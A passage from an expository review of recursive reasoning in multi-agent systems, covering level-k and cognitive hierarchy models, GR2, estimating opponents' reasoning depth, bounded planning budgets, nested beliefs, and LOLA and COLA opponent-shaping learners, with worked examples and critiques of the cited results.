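A level-k agent imagines an action it might take at level k−2, predicts the opponent's reply at level k−1, and responds to that reply. The policy at level k−2 expands in the same way until the recursion reaches level 0, where the policy is usually to choose actions uniformly at random.

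GR2 uses a single typical action at each lower level, because averaging over every possible action at every level would take too long. Only the top level chooses randomly. GR2 also uses the same two networks at every level, one for the agent's responses and one for the opponent's, and an agent that reasons more deeply alternates between them more times. An extra term in the training objective rewards the agent when its action at one level does better than its action two levels below.

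Two level-3 agents played a guessing game in which the target was 0.7 times the average. At step 400 of training, one agent reasoned from an opponent's guess of 25.34 to its own response of 19.98, then to the opponent's predicted answer of 20.76, and finally to its own guess of 17.62. These responses were still inaccurate. The best answer to a guess in this two-player game is about 54 percent of that guess, so the best answer to 25.34 is about 13.6, and answering 19.98 with a higher number is a mistake.

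A second version, GR2-M, follows the cognitive hierarchy and weights the levels by a Poisson distribution. But as written, its formula mixes the agent's own policies for levels 0 to k, whereas a player in the cognitive hierarchy chooses one best response to a mixture of other players at levels 0 to k−1. With k = 2 and τ = 1.5, the formula would give about 28 percent of the weight to the agent's own random level-0 policy, which a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy would never follow.

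GR2 trains the agent with a soft actor-critic method, which builds in noisy choice by rewarding some randomness in the policy as well as high payoffs. At each update, the agent draws past experiences from memory and works out its action for them by reasoning up to level k. It corrects the critic's estimates using the rewards it received and shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated value. It then refits its opponent model using the same formula as PR2, which again assumes that the others act in the agent's interest. Wen and colleagues justify that assumption only for cooperative games.

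### Two theorems about GR2

Wen and colleagues prove that GR2 always has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium by treating the steps of reasoning as moves in a longer game and applying a general result about finite games. In such an equilibrium, every step of an agent's reasoning is optimal given its beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule. These beliefs only have to be consistent with the agent's prior about how deeply its opponent reasons, so an agent whose prior is wrong can still be in equilibrium.

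They also prove that learning converges in games with two players, two actions each, and an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let x and y be the differences between the two players' probabilities and their equilibrium values. In the row-and-column game above, ordinary learning follows

dx/dt = −2y, dy/dt = 2x

which keeps x² + y² constant, so the players circle forever. Suppose instead that each player responds to where the other's next adjustment will lead, looking ahead by a small amount ζ. The equations become

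dx/dt = −4ζx − 2y, dy/dt = 2x − 4ζy

and x² + y² shrinks at a rate of 8ζ. With ζ = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium halves about every 1.7 units of time. Higher levels also converge if ζ is small enough.

The proof covers a simpler algorithm than the one used in the experiments. In the simpler algorithm, each player works out the opponent's next adjustment from the opponent's payoffs, whereas the trained agents use their own payoffs. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks or games with more than one state.

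### How GR2 performed

In the guessing game, groups of 2 or 10 copies of the same algorithm trained together for 400 rounds of 10 steps. The reward depended on how close each guess was to p times the average. With p = 0.7 the equilibrium is 0, and with p = 1.1 Wen and colleagues take it to be the maximum, 100. The table gives the numbers the agents settled on. The GR2 results are for the basic version, without the Poisson mixture. DDPG learns without modelling the other agents, and DDPG-ToM adds a model of how the others' mental states affect them.

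| Game | GR2, level 3 | GR2, level 2 | GR2, level 1 | PR2 | DDPG-ToM | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, 2 agents | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 18.6 |
| p = 0.7, 10 agents | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 30.2 |
| p = 1.1, 10 agents | 99.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 68.2 | 52.2 |

GR2 came closest to the equilibrium every time, which is an odd measure of success for a method meant to handle bounded rationality. In experiments that Camerer and colleagues analysed, people in groups of seven guessed 38.9 on average with p = 0.7. With p = 1.1, on a scale from 100 to 200, the average guess was 152.1, just above the midpoint. The algorithm closest to people in both games was DDPG, which has no model of others. This comparison slightly disadvantages GR2, since people also approach the equilibrium with practice and the agents had trained for thousands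 of steps. Even so, an agent that plays well against bounded opponents should not always choose the equilibrium. If its only opponent keeps guessing 10 in the game with p = 0.7, its best guess is about 5.4.

The results also suggest that a level in GR2 means something different from a level in Camerer's model. In Camerer's model, a level-1 player in a large group would guess 35 with p = 0.7 and 55 with p = 1.1, while GR2's level-1 agents settled on 0.3 and 92.2. Training changes what the lower levels do, so an agent can reach the equilibrium over many rounds without reasoning deeply in any one of them, much as Nagel's human players did.

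In the stag hunt, all the GR2 agents, along with PR2 and DDPG-ToM, learned to hunt the stag and earned the maximum reward of 4. The remaining algorithms reached the poorer outcome or something in between. Higher levels of GR2 learned faster, and the Poisson version learned faster than the basic one. However, the PR2 calculation above showed that a single step of reasoning is enough to favour the stag if the agent assumes that its partner will be helpful. The result may therefore be due more to that assumption than to deeper reasoning.

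In the last test, cooperative navigation, two agents had to move towards two landmarks without colliding. GR2 scored highest both with copies of itself and, on average, when paired with ten other algorithms. The mixed pairings are the best evidence that GR2 can cope with unfamiliar partners, although every algorithm did better with its own copies. Adding levels of reasoning did not always help. In the guessing game, GR2 converged at levels 1 to 3 but not at level 4, where its results varied widely. Wen and colleagues note that a level-4 agent uses its imperfect opponent model twice in one chain of reasoning, which amplifies the model's errors.

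### Choosing the bottom level and the mean

Wen and colleagues used a mean level of 1.5 in GR2's experiments because it gave the best score in cooperative navigation. The value matches the estimate for people, but since they chose it for its score, the match does not show that their agents reason like people. Someone applying GR2 to new opponents would have to choose the mean again or have the agent update it during play.

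The assumption that level-0 agents act uniformly at random also has a weak justification outside the laboratory. Camerer and colleagues call it a placeholder. It helps when fitting a model to data, because every action has some probability and so a single unexpected choice cannot reduce the likelihood of the whole model to zero. But a robot that picks its movements at random mostly jitters around its starting point, and learning to respond to that may prepare an agent poorly for any real partner.

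Cohen and Agmon (2022), in *Optimizing Multi-Agent Coordination via Hierarchical Graph Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning*, prove that mixing in a level 0 that plays uniformly at random can bias the policy the agent finally learns. The bias is larger the further random play is from the best policy. Their method, GrPR2-CH, extends GR2's Poisson version to agents that interact only with certain neighbours, who can change over time. With τ = 1.5 and three levels, their mixture gives random play a weight of about 24 percent.

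They also conclude that level 3 is optimal. Their proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the probabilities of moving between states satisfy a similar bound. From this they derive an upper limit on how much an agent's expected return can change between two levels. The limit depends on how much the agent's beliefs about other agents' levels change. They then compare the limit for each step up with the limit for the step before, and find that the ratio is largest at levels 3 and 4. They prefer level 3 partly because of GR2's errors at level 4.

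A limit on the size of a change does not guarantee that the change is an improvement. In Cohen and Agmon's own experiment with four agents in cooperative navigation, the best return during training was worse at level 3 (−60.7) than at level 2 (−47.8). MADDPG, which they classify as level 0, reached −56.8. Level 2 also beat level 3 with eight agents. They suggest that the task may not satisfy the assumption about transitions.

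### Two agents that each expect a shallower opponent

Suppose that agent A reasons at level a and agent B at level b. In the level-k model, A is right about B's level only if b = a − 1, and B is right about A's level only if a = b − 1. These cannot both hold, so at most one agent is right. If the two have the same level, both are wrong. The cognitive hierarchy model does not fix this, because two agents at the same level each give zero probability to the other's true level.

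Being wrong about how other agents reason is sometimes harmless. Once one level plays an equilibrium strategy without randomising, every higher level plays it too, so agents at those levels still predict each other's actions correctly. In other cases the error leads agents to choose badly. If everyone in the two-thirds game is a level-2 player in the level-k model, they all expect an average of 33.3 and guess 22.2, but the target is 14.8. Partners at the same level can also fail to coordinate.

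The assumption has some support as a description of people. Camerer and colleagues defend it as a form of overconfidence, and their model fitted five data sets less well when they let players recognise others at their own level. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) also found in experiments that players in some games underestimated how strongly others respond to payoffs. But the assumption is false for artificial agents in self-play, because they are designed to reason to the same depth. Two level-3 GR2 agents run the same algorithm, yet each treats the other as a level-2 agent.

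Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the inconsistency by moving the recursion into each learning step. If θᵢ stands for the parameters of agent i's policy and η for the learning rate, the update at level k is

θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θᵢ + η · ∇Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

At level 1, each agent responds to the others' current policies. At level 2, it starts again from its original parameters and responds to the policies the others would have after their level-1 updates, and so on. Let L measure how sensitive each agent's gradient is to the others' parameters, and let n be the number of agents. If η·L·(n−1) is below 1, the updates converge as the level k grows, and in the limit every agent responds to exactly the policies the others are about to adopt. If that product is 0.5, each further level at least halves the bound on the remaining change.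 The method outperformed existing algorithms in StarCraft II battles and in simulated robots with different agents controlling different parts. However, it relies on centralised training, so it cannot directly help an agent that meets agents it has not trained with.

An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent can choose among policies already trained for different levels of the hierarchy, without assuming that the opponent is exactly one level below it. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) trained a team of pursuers to catch evaders of different levels, then kept the resulting policies fixed. They compared two ways of choosing a policy during a chase. One identified the evader's level and used the matching policy, while the other used reinforcement learning to learn which policy earned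 the most reward. The second method did better, and it often chose a policy trained against a level other than the evader's own.

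## Estimating how deeply another agent reasons

In a level-k hierarchy, an agent does best to reason exactly one step further than its opponent, so a fixed depth suits only one kind of opponent. An agent can instead estimate the opponent's depth from the opponent's moves. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) argue in *Game Theory of Mind* that bounded players have to do this to respond well, because each stops reasoning at some depth that the other doesn't know. Two players with unlimited reasoning would not need to know each other's depth. They would keep stepping above each other until a further step no longer changed what they did, which would leave them in a quantal response equilibrium.

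### A stag hunt with a partner of unknown depth

Yoshida and colleagues describe an agent by the value it gives to each state, which is the payoff there plus all the payoffs it expects later. The agent moves from state j to state i with probability

P(i | j) ∝ P₀(i | j) · exp(λ·v(i))

Here v is the value and λ is the choice precision, set to 1. P₀ describes how the agent would move if it had no preferences, and it excludes impossible moves such as walking through a wall.

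The value of a state depends on where the other agent will go next, so each agent's values depend on the other's. Yoshida and colleagues compute these values one order at a time. The orders match the levels of a level-k hierarchy in which level-0 agents move at random, so a first-order agent computes its values as if the other agent moved at random.

In the simulation, two hunters move along a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit at position 4 and a stag at position 12. A hunter can catch the rabbit alone, but the stag pays off only if both hunters are at or near it. Low-order hunters end up at the rabbit because they treat their partner as aimless and therefore unlikely to help with the stag. High-order hunters both go for the stag. The PR2 agents in the previous section also learned to hunt the stag, but they assumed that their partner would be helpful. Here, each hunter predicts its partner's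 behavior from the partner's own payoffs, and the hunters cooperate only when they reason more deeply.

A hunter that does not know its partner's order first gives equal probability to every order up to some limit K. After each move, it updates these probabilities, picks the most probable order, and plays one order higher. It therefore never plays above order K+1 and cannot recognise a partner whose order is above K. In a simulated game between hunters with limits of 4 and 3, the first hunter needed about 20 moves to find the order at which the second had stopped.

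An experimenter can use the same calculation to test whether players make such estimates. Yoshida and colleagues compared models in which each player keeps to one order throughout with models in which each player re-estimates the other's order after every move. They considered 50 models for the simulated game, and the correct one received a probability of 94.5 percent. But orders from 4 upwards produce nearly identical values in this game, so for players with higher limits they could conclude only that K was at least 5.

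Six people then played a version on a grid, with one stag and two rabbits. A rabbit was worth 10 points to whoever caught it, and the stag was worth 20 to each hunter. The other hunter was a computer agent that followed either a first-order policy, which went for a rabbit unless both hunters were close to the stag, or a fifth-order policy, which chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Over 240 rounds, the models with re-estimation fit people's choices better than the fixed ones, and K = 5 fit best.

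An estimate of 5 is far above the mean of about 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues found. Yoshida and colleagues suggest the results differ because most earlier experiments used games played only once, where players have less reason to plan for future interactions. But the deeper computer agent was of order 5, so the players never needed to consider a higher order. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people adjust to their partner than that they reason at order 5.

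Yoshida and colleagues also used the fixed models to test a rival explanation. They show that two agents who do not reason about each other, but whose rewards include a suitable concern for the other's payoff, can settle into exactly the same behaviour as two self-interested deep reasoners. The two kinds of agent can be told apart only before their behaviour settles, because only the reasoners adjust their strategy to the partner they are playing with.

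Each player in this model assumes that the other reasons at a fixed order, even though the other is also adjusting. Without that assumption, a player would have to model the other's estimate of the player's own order, and the regress would return at a higher level. Yoshida and colleagues accept this limit but note that a model of deception would have to go beyond it.

### Bayes' rule for levels

The estimate in the stag hunt is a case of a general rule. If an opponent takes actions a₁ to aₜ in states s₁ to sₜ, the probability that it reasons at level k is

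P(k | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(k) · πₖ(a₁ | s₁) · … · πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)

P(k) is the prior probability that the agent reasons at level k, and πₖ is the level-k policy. The policies need some noise, because otherwise a single mistake by the agent could permanently rule out its true level.

Suppose agent A plays rock-paper-scissors against B, and both have recently favoured paper. A level-0 player repeats the move it has favoured recently, so B plays paper at level 0. At level 1, B expects A to play paper and plays scissors to beat it. At level 2, B expects A to play scissors and plays rock. Suppose also that B makes the move for its level 80 percent of the time and each other move 10 percent of the time. B plays rock now, and plays it again later, after A has switched to favouring scissors.

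| B's level | Prior | Expected move, first round | After B plays rock | Expected move, later round | After B plays rock again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Paper | 10% | Paper | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | Scissors | 13% | Rock | 14% |
| 2 | 30% | Rock | 77% | Rock | 85% |

The first rock raises the probability of level 2 from 30 to 77 percent. The second almost rules out level 0, but level 2 remains exactly six times as probable as level 1, because both levels predicted rock and an action only helps distinguish levels that make different predictions about it.

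A still has to turn these probabilities into a move. Yoshida's hunters respond to the single most probable level, which can be a mistake. Suppose A thinks B will play paper with 40 percent probability, rock with 35 percent and scissors with 25 percent. Scissors beats B's most likely move, winning 40 percent of the time and losing 35 percent. Paper wins 35 percent of the time and loses 25 percent, so it is the better choice.

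In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) model people playing such games as using the whole distribution over levels. A player in the model tracks which moves the opponent has favoured recently, works out what each level would do, updates the probability of each level, and responds to the prediction weighted by those probabilities. The researchers tested the model on 553 people in nine versions of rock-paper-scissors, and it explained play better than several alternatives, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play. They also checked the bottom level against data instead of assuming it. A rule based on how often the opponent had made each move fitted better than rules based on rewards.

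In some of these experiments, 86 people faced artificial opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. About 78 percent of the players identified the right level. Players scored above chance against all three levels, but did less well against deeper opponents. Buergi and colleagues built the artificial opponents from a simplified version of their own model, which made levels easier to detect than they might be outside the experiment. But their model also outperformed the alternatives when people played each other.

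For 79 percent of the players, the estimated maximum level was 3, the level needed to beat a level-2 opponent. As in the stag hunt, this was the highest level needed against the artificial opponents, so neither study shows where people's limit lies. Both show that people can reason more deeply than they do in a game played once, if they get feedback and have a reason to.

Artificial agents can make the same kind of estimate. The adaptive agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* estimates its partner's depth of reasoning during play. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used Buergi's model and found that GPT-5 agents adapted their own depth to their opponent.

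### Estimating the mean level

GR2 agents use a Poisson mixture of levels whose mean, τ, stays fixed during play. Zhu and colleagues let an agent update τ as it plays. The agent starts with a Gamma distribution over τ, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b:

p(τ) ∝ τᵃ⁻¹ · e^(−bτ)

If the opponent plays at level k in one round, the Poisson formula makes the probability of that observation proportional to τᵏ·e^(−τ). Multiplying the prior by one such factor for each of m rounds gives

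p(τ | k₁, …, kₘ) ∝ τ^(a + Σk − 1) · e^(−(b + m)τ)

This is another Gamma distribution, with parameters a + Σk and b + m, so the agent only has to keep two running totals. Its new estimate of the mean level is

(a + Σk) / (b + m)

With a = 3 and b = 2, the agent starts with an estimate of 1.5. If it then observes levels 1, 2, 0 and 1, the estimate becomes (3 + 4)/(2 + 4), or about 1.17. The prior counts as two earlier rounds with an average level of 1.5, and the four new rounds average 1.

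The scheme assumes that the agent can observe the level its opponent played at in each round. But the agent sees only actions, and in the later round of the rock-paper-scissors example, level-1 and level-2 players were equally likely to play rock. The agent could apply Bayes' rule to the levels and then add the expected level to its total, but the result would only approximate the correct distribution.

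The Poisson assumption also suits a varied population better than a single opponent. If an opponent always plays at level 2 and the agent observes this perfectly, the estimate of τ approaches 2, but a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 makes levels 1 and 2 equally likely. A level-3 agent using this mixture would give weights of 20, 40 and 40 percent to levels 0, 1 and 2, however many rounds it had watched. An agent using the plain Bayesian rule would become almost certain that the opponent plays at level 2.

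Updating τ also adds computation when each level responds to a mixture of the levels below it, because new weights change the best responses and the agent has to recompute the policies after every update. The policies stay the same if each level responds only to the one directly below. Zhu and colleagues left experiments to future work, so nobody has shown that updating τ this way improves an agent's results.

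### Inferring drivers' levels and rewards together

So far, the observer has known what the other agent wants, but on a road it usually doesn't. A driver who lets another car merge may value safety highly, or may expect the other car to push in. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer both the drivers' rewards and their reasoning levels from recorded traffic. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

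Their drivers follow a quantal level-k model, meaning level-k with softmax choice. A level-0 driver maximises immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. The reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, and the algorithm estimates the weights. It starts with a guess at the weights and computes the policy each driver would follow at each level. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate each driver's level in each recorded encounter, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded driving more probable. It repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

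Tian and colleagues assume that each driver predicts the others as if they shared its own choice precision. A driver who chooses precisely must therefore expect everyone else to be equally precise, so the model cannot represent a good driver who allows for other people's mistakes.

The algorithm was trained on 30 real encounters in which one car had to merge into an occupied lane, and tested on another 15. It was compared with a method based on PR2, in which every agent reasons one step, and with one that assigns the roles of leader and follower in advance.

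| Method | Distance from the real trajectories | Correct on whether a driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step (PR2) | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower fixed | 24.02 | 60% |

The methods also gave different estimates of what the drivers wanted. When the algorithm inferred levels, the merging driver appeared to balance all three goals, while the driver with right of way appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort. Under the PR2 assumption, both appeared to care mainly about safety and comfort, and in one reconstructed encounter both cars tried to give way until the end of the lane forced one of them to merge. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, but the estimates made by inferring levels are more plausible and reproduced the driving better.

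The test has only 15 encounters, so the percentages for yielding would correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct answers. PR2 also differs from the quantal level-k model both in depth and in predicting the others' replies to each action. A version of Tian's model with every driver fixed at level 1 would have shown more clearly how much inferring the levels contributes.

The algorithm also assumes that a driver's level stays constant throughout an encounter. Tian and colleagues noticed in the traffic data that this may be false for a short period at the start, when drivers seem to compete to out-reason each other.

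### Measuring ability as a planning budget

Even a driver who understands other drivers well can choose badly because they did not look far enough ahead. Some researchers therefore estimate an agent's planning budget, which is the amount of computation it uses before acting. Unlike depth, which counts only steps of reasoning about others, a planning budget can include any kind of search.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) developed this idea in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* to address a weakness of the softmax rule. A person who prefers an orange star to a blue one might walk to the orange star in a maze where the route to it is obvious, yet settle for the blue star in a maze where that route is equally short but harder to find. A limited search can explain this change, but the softmax rule cannot, because it makes the probability of an action depend only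 on the action's true value, which is the same in both mazes.

In their model, an agent with reward function R draws a budget β from a distribution p(β) that is specific to that agent or its group. An observer who cannot see the budget averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ p(β) · π(a | s; R, β)

The observer then looks for the rewards and the budget distribution that make the observed actions most probable. Trying every budget separately would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A 20-step search also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps, so evaluating all 20 budgets takes no longer than evaluating the largest.

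The first test used simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. The model inferred how far ahead each agent searched almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of moves, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model. However, the simulated agents searched exactly as the model assumed.

In the game used for the second test, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener picks it. A literal listener considers only what the words normally mean. A pragmatic speaker predicts how a literal listener would react and favours words that lead to the right colour. Suppose the target is purple but another colour is more purple. If a literal listener would pick the target 50 percent of the time on hearing "purple" and 90 percent of the time on hearing "blue", the speaker says "blue" with probability 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 64 percent. A pragmatic listener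 can reason about that speaker in turn, and the budget is the number of these rounds of reasoning about the other person.

From 948 games between people, Jacob and colleagues inferred that the least successful players spoke only literally and that stronger players mixed literal and pragmatic speech. The finding is plausible, but it hardly improved prediction. The model identified the speaker's target 84.0 percent of the time when it estimated reasoning budgets separately for each skill level, compared with 83.9 percent for a softmax version and 83.3 percent for a purely literal model. When it estimated budgets by the difficulty of the colours, its accuracy was 82.7 percent, lower than the literal model's.

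The chess results are more persuasive as a measure of ability. In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examines in a tree search. The estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed per move, as it should if it measures how much people think. Prediction again improved only slightly, from 43.6 percent of moves with a fixed budget to 44.2 percent with an estimated one.

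An observer may need to account for an agent's planning budget only to infer its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a while, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. For each search, the agent draws a random limit on the number of states it will examine, which averages 38 with the paper's usual settings.

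The Sequential Inverse Plan Search algorithm uses particles like those of the interactive particle filter. Each particle combines a possible goal with a partial plan, which the algorithm extends only when the agent's actions go past its end. Because the plans can be incomplete, the algorithm can infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. In one puzzle, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors but uses its first key before collecting the others it needs. A perfect planner with that goal would never do this, but one that stopped searching too soon might. The algorithm correctly infers that the agent wants the blue gem.

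In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such attempts and judged the agent's goal as it moved. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of a method that assumes full planning with softmax noise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the algorithm when its assumed budget was wrong. When the agents' limit averaged 8 states instead of 38, the algorithm's accuracy fell from 73 to 53 percent in the gem puzzle, where guessing among the three goals would give 33 percent. In a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, it fell from 87 to 70 percent. They attribute part of the loss to the agents' erratic behaviour, which revealed less about their goals. On puzzles solved by five people, whose planning method was unknown, the algorithm was right 79 and 73 percent of the time.

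These puzzles had between 3 and 20 possible goals, which the observer knew in advance. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) drops that restriction for robots that learn from demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intent as a program, which can include subgoals and the order of steps, and tests each candidate program against a boundedly rational planner.

How far ahead people plan can also change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, address the assumption of constant ability that Tian and colleagues had flagged, but for planning ahead rather than reasoning about others. They learn one reward function and several policies that maximize it with different amounts of foresight, then estimate how much weight to give each policy in each situation. Compared with a standard method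 that assumes unlimited foresight, their method raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55 to 65 percent for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63 to 72 percent for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

Kim and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and planning can produce the same behaviour, so an observer must assume something about planning before inferring rewards. Researchers who control the experiment can at least choose situations in which behaviour is more informative. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) does this for planning ability by selecting the environments in which people's actions should reveal the most about how they plan.

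## Mutual prediction without a limit on depth

Agents that assume a limited depth of reasoning are often wrong about each other, whether they fix that depth in advance or estimate it during play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should instead predict each other consistently, so that each agent's predictions fit what the others do, including what the others do because of their own predictions. If this is possible, agents do not in principle need a depth limit, which results only from building predictions one level at a time.

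### Infinitely nested beliefs from a finite description

Game theorists encountered the regress in games where players have private information. Following John Harsanyi, they give each player a type, which specifies the player's preferences and beliefs about the other players' types. Because those types also include beliefs about types, each type implies an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which contains every such hierarchy consistent with the model.

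An infinite hierarchy of beliefs can have a very short description. Suppose it is common knowledge that two agents in the tiger problem each hear one growl, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Each agent then has only two possible types, "heard left" and "heard right". As in the earlier example, an agent that heard left is 74.5 percent sure that the other agent heard left too. It is also 74.5 percent sure that the other agent is 74.5 percent sure that the first agent heard left, and its beliefs at any further depth can be calculated from the same small table of probabilities. Unlike the models in an I-POMDP, the types refer only to each other, so there is no bottom level to specify.

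The description grows once the agents start to act, because the number of things each might have seen and done grows exponentially with time. Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling (2008), in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, developed an algorithm that keeps it small. The algorithm stores a set of trajectories, which are possible sequences of states and joint actions, and a set of possible histories for each agent, which record what that agent did and observed. It also stores two kinds of probability:

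α(x | h) = how likely an agent with history h considers trajectory x

β(h | x) = how likely the agent is to have history h if x is what happened

To work out what agent i thinks that j thinks, the algorithm uses α to go from i's history to the possible trajectories, β to go from those to j's possible histories, and α again to go from those histories back to trajectories. It can repeat this loop as often as a question requires without having to write down the infinite sequence.

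In one test, only the listener could hear the tiger, and only the opener could open doors. The listener could send the opener a signal for left or right. Each agent acted once it was more than 80 percent sure where the tiger was. Although their policies depended only on beliefs about the tiger, both had to keep track of the other's beliefs. To learn from a signal, the opener had to infer what the listener had heard. The listener could not observe the opener's actions, so it had to work out when the opener would be sure enough to open a door, because growls heard before that point would no longer be useful.

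The algorithm drops sequences that everybody knows to be impossible, merges histories that lead to the same beliefs, and starts over whenever the agents agree on the probabilities of the current state. With all three steps, it tracked the beliefs in this problem exactly in a fraction of a second per update, however long the agents had been playing, whereas the time grew exponentially without them. In a harder problem, where two robots pushed boxes around a grid, the exact version could not get past the fifth time step. Zettlemoyer and colleagues then kept only the 100 most likely sequences in each distribution, which gave good estimates in a reasonable time.

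They also tested the muddy children puzzle, where deep nesting visibly affects behaviour. Several children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and all know that at least one forehead is muddy. In each round, any child who knows that its own forehead is muddy raises a hand. If only one child is muddy, it sees only clean foreheads and raises its hand in the first round. If two are muddy, each sees one muddy forehead, and when the other child doesn't raise a hand in the first round, infers that its own must be muddy too. With m muddy children, all m raise their hands in round m, and each extra muddy child adds another layer of reasoning about what the others would have known. The algorithm reproduced this behaviour with up to ten agents, taking a few seconds per step.

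These results remove the limit on how deeply beliefs can be nested, but they do not address how agents choose what to do, because every agent's policy is fixed in advance and known to all. If agents also have to work out their best responses, the regress returns because each policy depends on the others.

### Learning from a learner

The regress also appears when agents learn by adjusting their policies. An ordinary learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed while it improves its own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, in which an agent looks one learning step ahead. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected rewards. Agent 1 tries to increase

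V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η·∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², and Δθ² is the step agent 2 would take if it were a naive learner, meaning one that simply follows its own gradient with step size η. With a linear approximation, agent 1's update becomes

Δθ¹ = δ·∇₁V¹ + δη·(∇₂V¹)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is ordinary learning with step size δ. In the second term, ∇₁∇₂V² describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V¹ describes how much agent 1 would gain if agent 2's policy moved in each direction. Agent 1 therefore changes its policy partly to make agent 2 learn something that benefits agent 1. The simplified algorithm in the GR2 convergence proof also anticipates the opponent's next step, but it treats that step as fixed.

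Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 0 and the other −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners usually learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time. Tit-for-tat makes cooperation more rewarding for the other player, so an agent that benefits when the other learns to cooperate has a reason to move towards it.

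The next step in the regress is a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes the other agent is an ordinary LOLA agent. The table gives the average reward per round for the learner in each row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

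An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning against either of the first two opponents. Against a LOLA agent, however, a second-order agent does worse than another LOLA agent would, even though only the second-order agent models its opponent correctly.

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them based on its behaviour. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate the parameters. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

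### Making the learners consistent

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly takes the other for a naive learner. Raising the order of both agents does not help directly, because each still expects the other to be one order lower. But if the updates change less and less as the order rises, they approach a limit at which both agents' assumptions are correct. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, define this consistency by a pair of equations. With L¹ and L² as losses to be minimised, and f₁ and f₂ as the two agents' updates, the updates are consistent if, for all parameters,

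f₁ = −α·∇₁L¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂)

f₂ = −α·∇₂L²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)

Each agent's update is then correct given the other's actual update. The look-ahead rate, α, is the size of the learning step that each agent assumes the other will take.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, solves these equations without working through each order in turn. It trains two neural networks to output f₁ and f₂ by reducing the difference between the two sides of each equation over many sampled parameters. The trained networks then provide the updates when the agents learn to play the game.

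Researchers had suspected that LOLA's inconsistency caused its best-known fault, which shows up in the "tandem game". One player chooses a number x and the other a number y, with losses

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y

Each player gains from raising its own number, x or y, but both suffer if the sum is large. Naive learners settle wherever x + y = 1. LOLA agents push the sum above 1 because each raises its number, expecting the other to lower its own in response. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the failure to LOLA agents trying to enforce compliance "by accelerating forwards".

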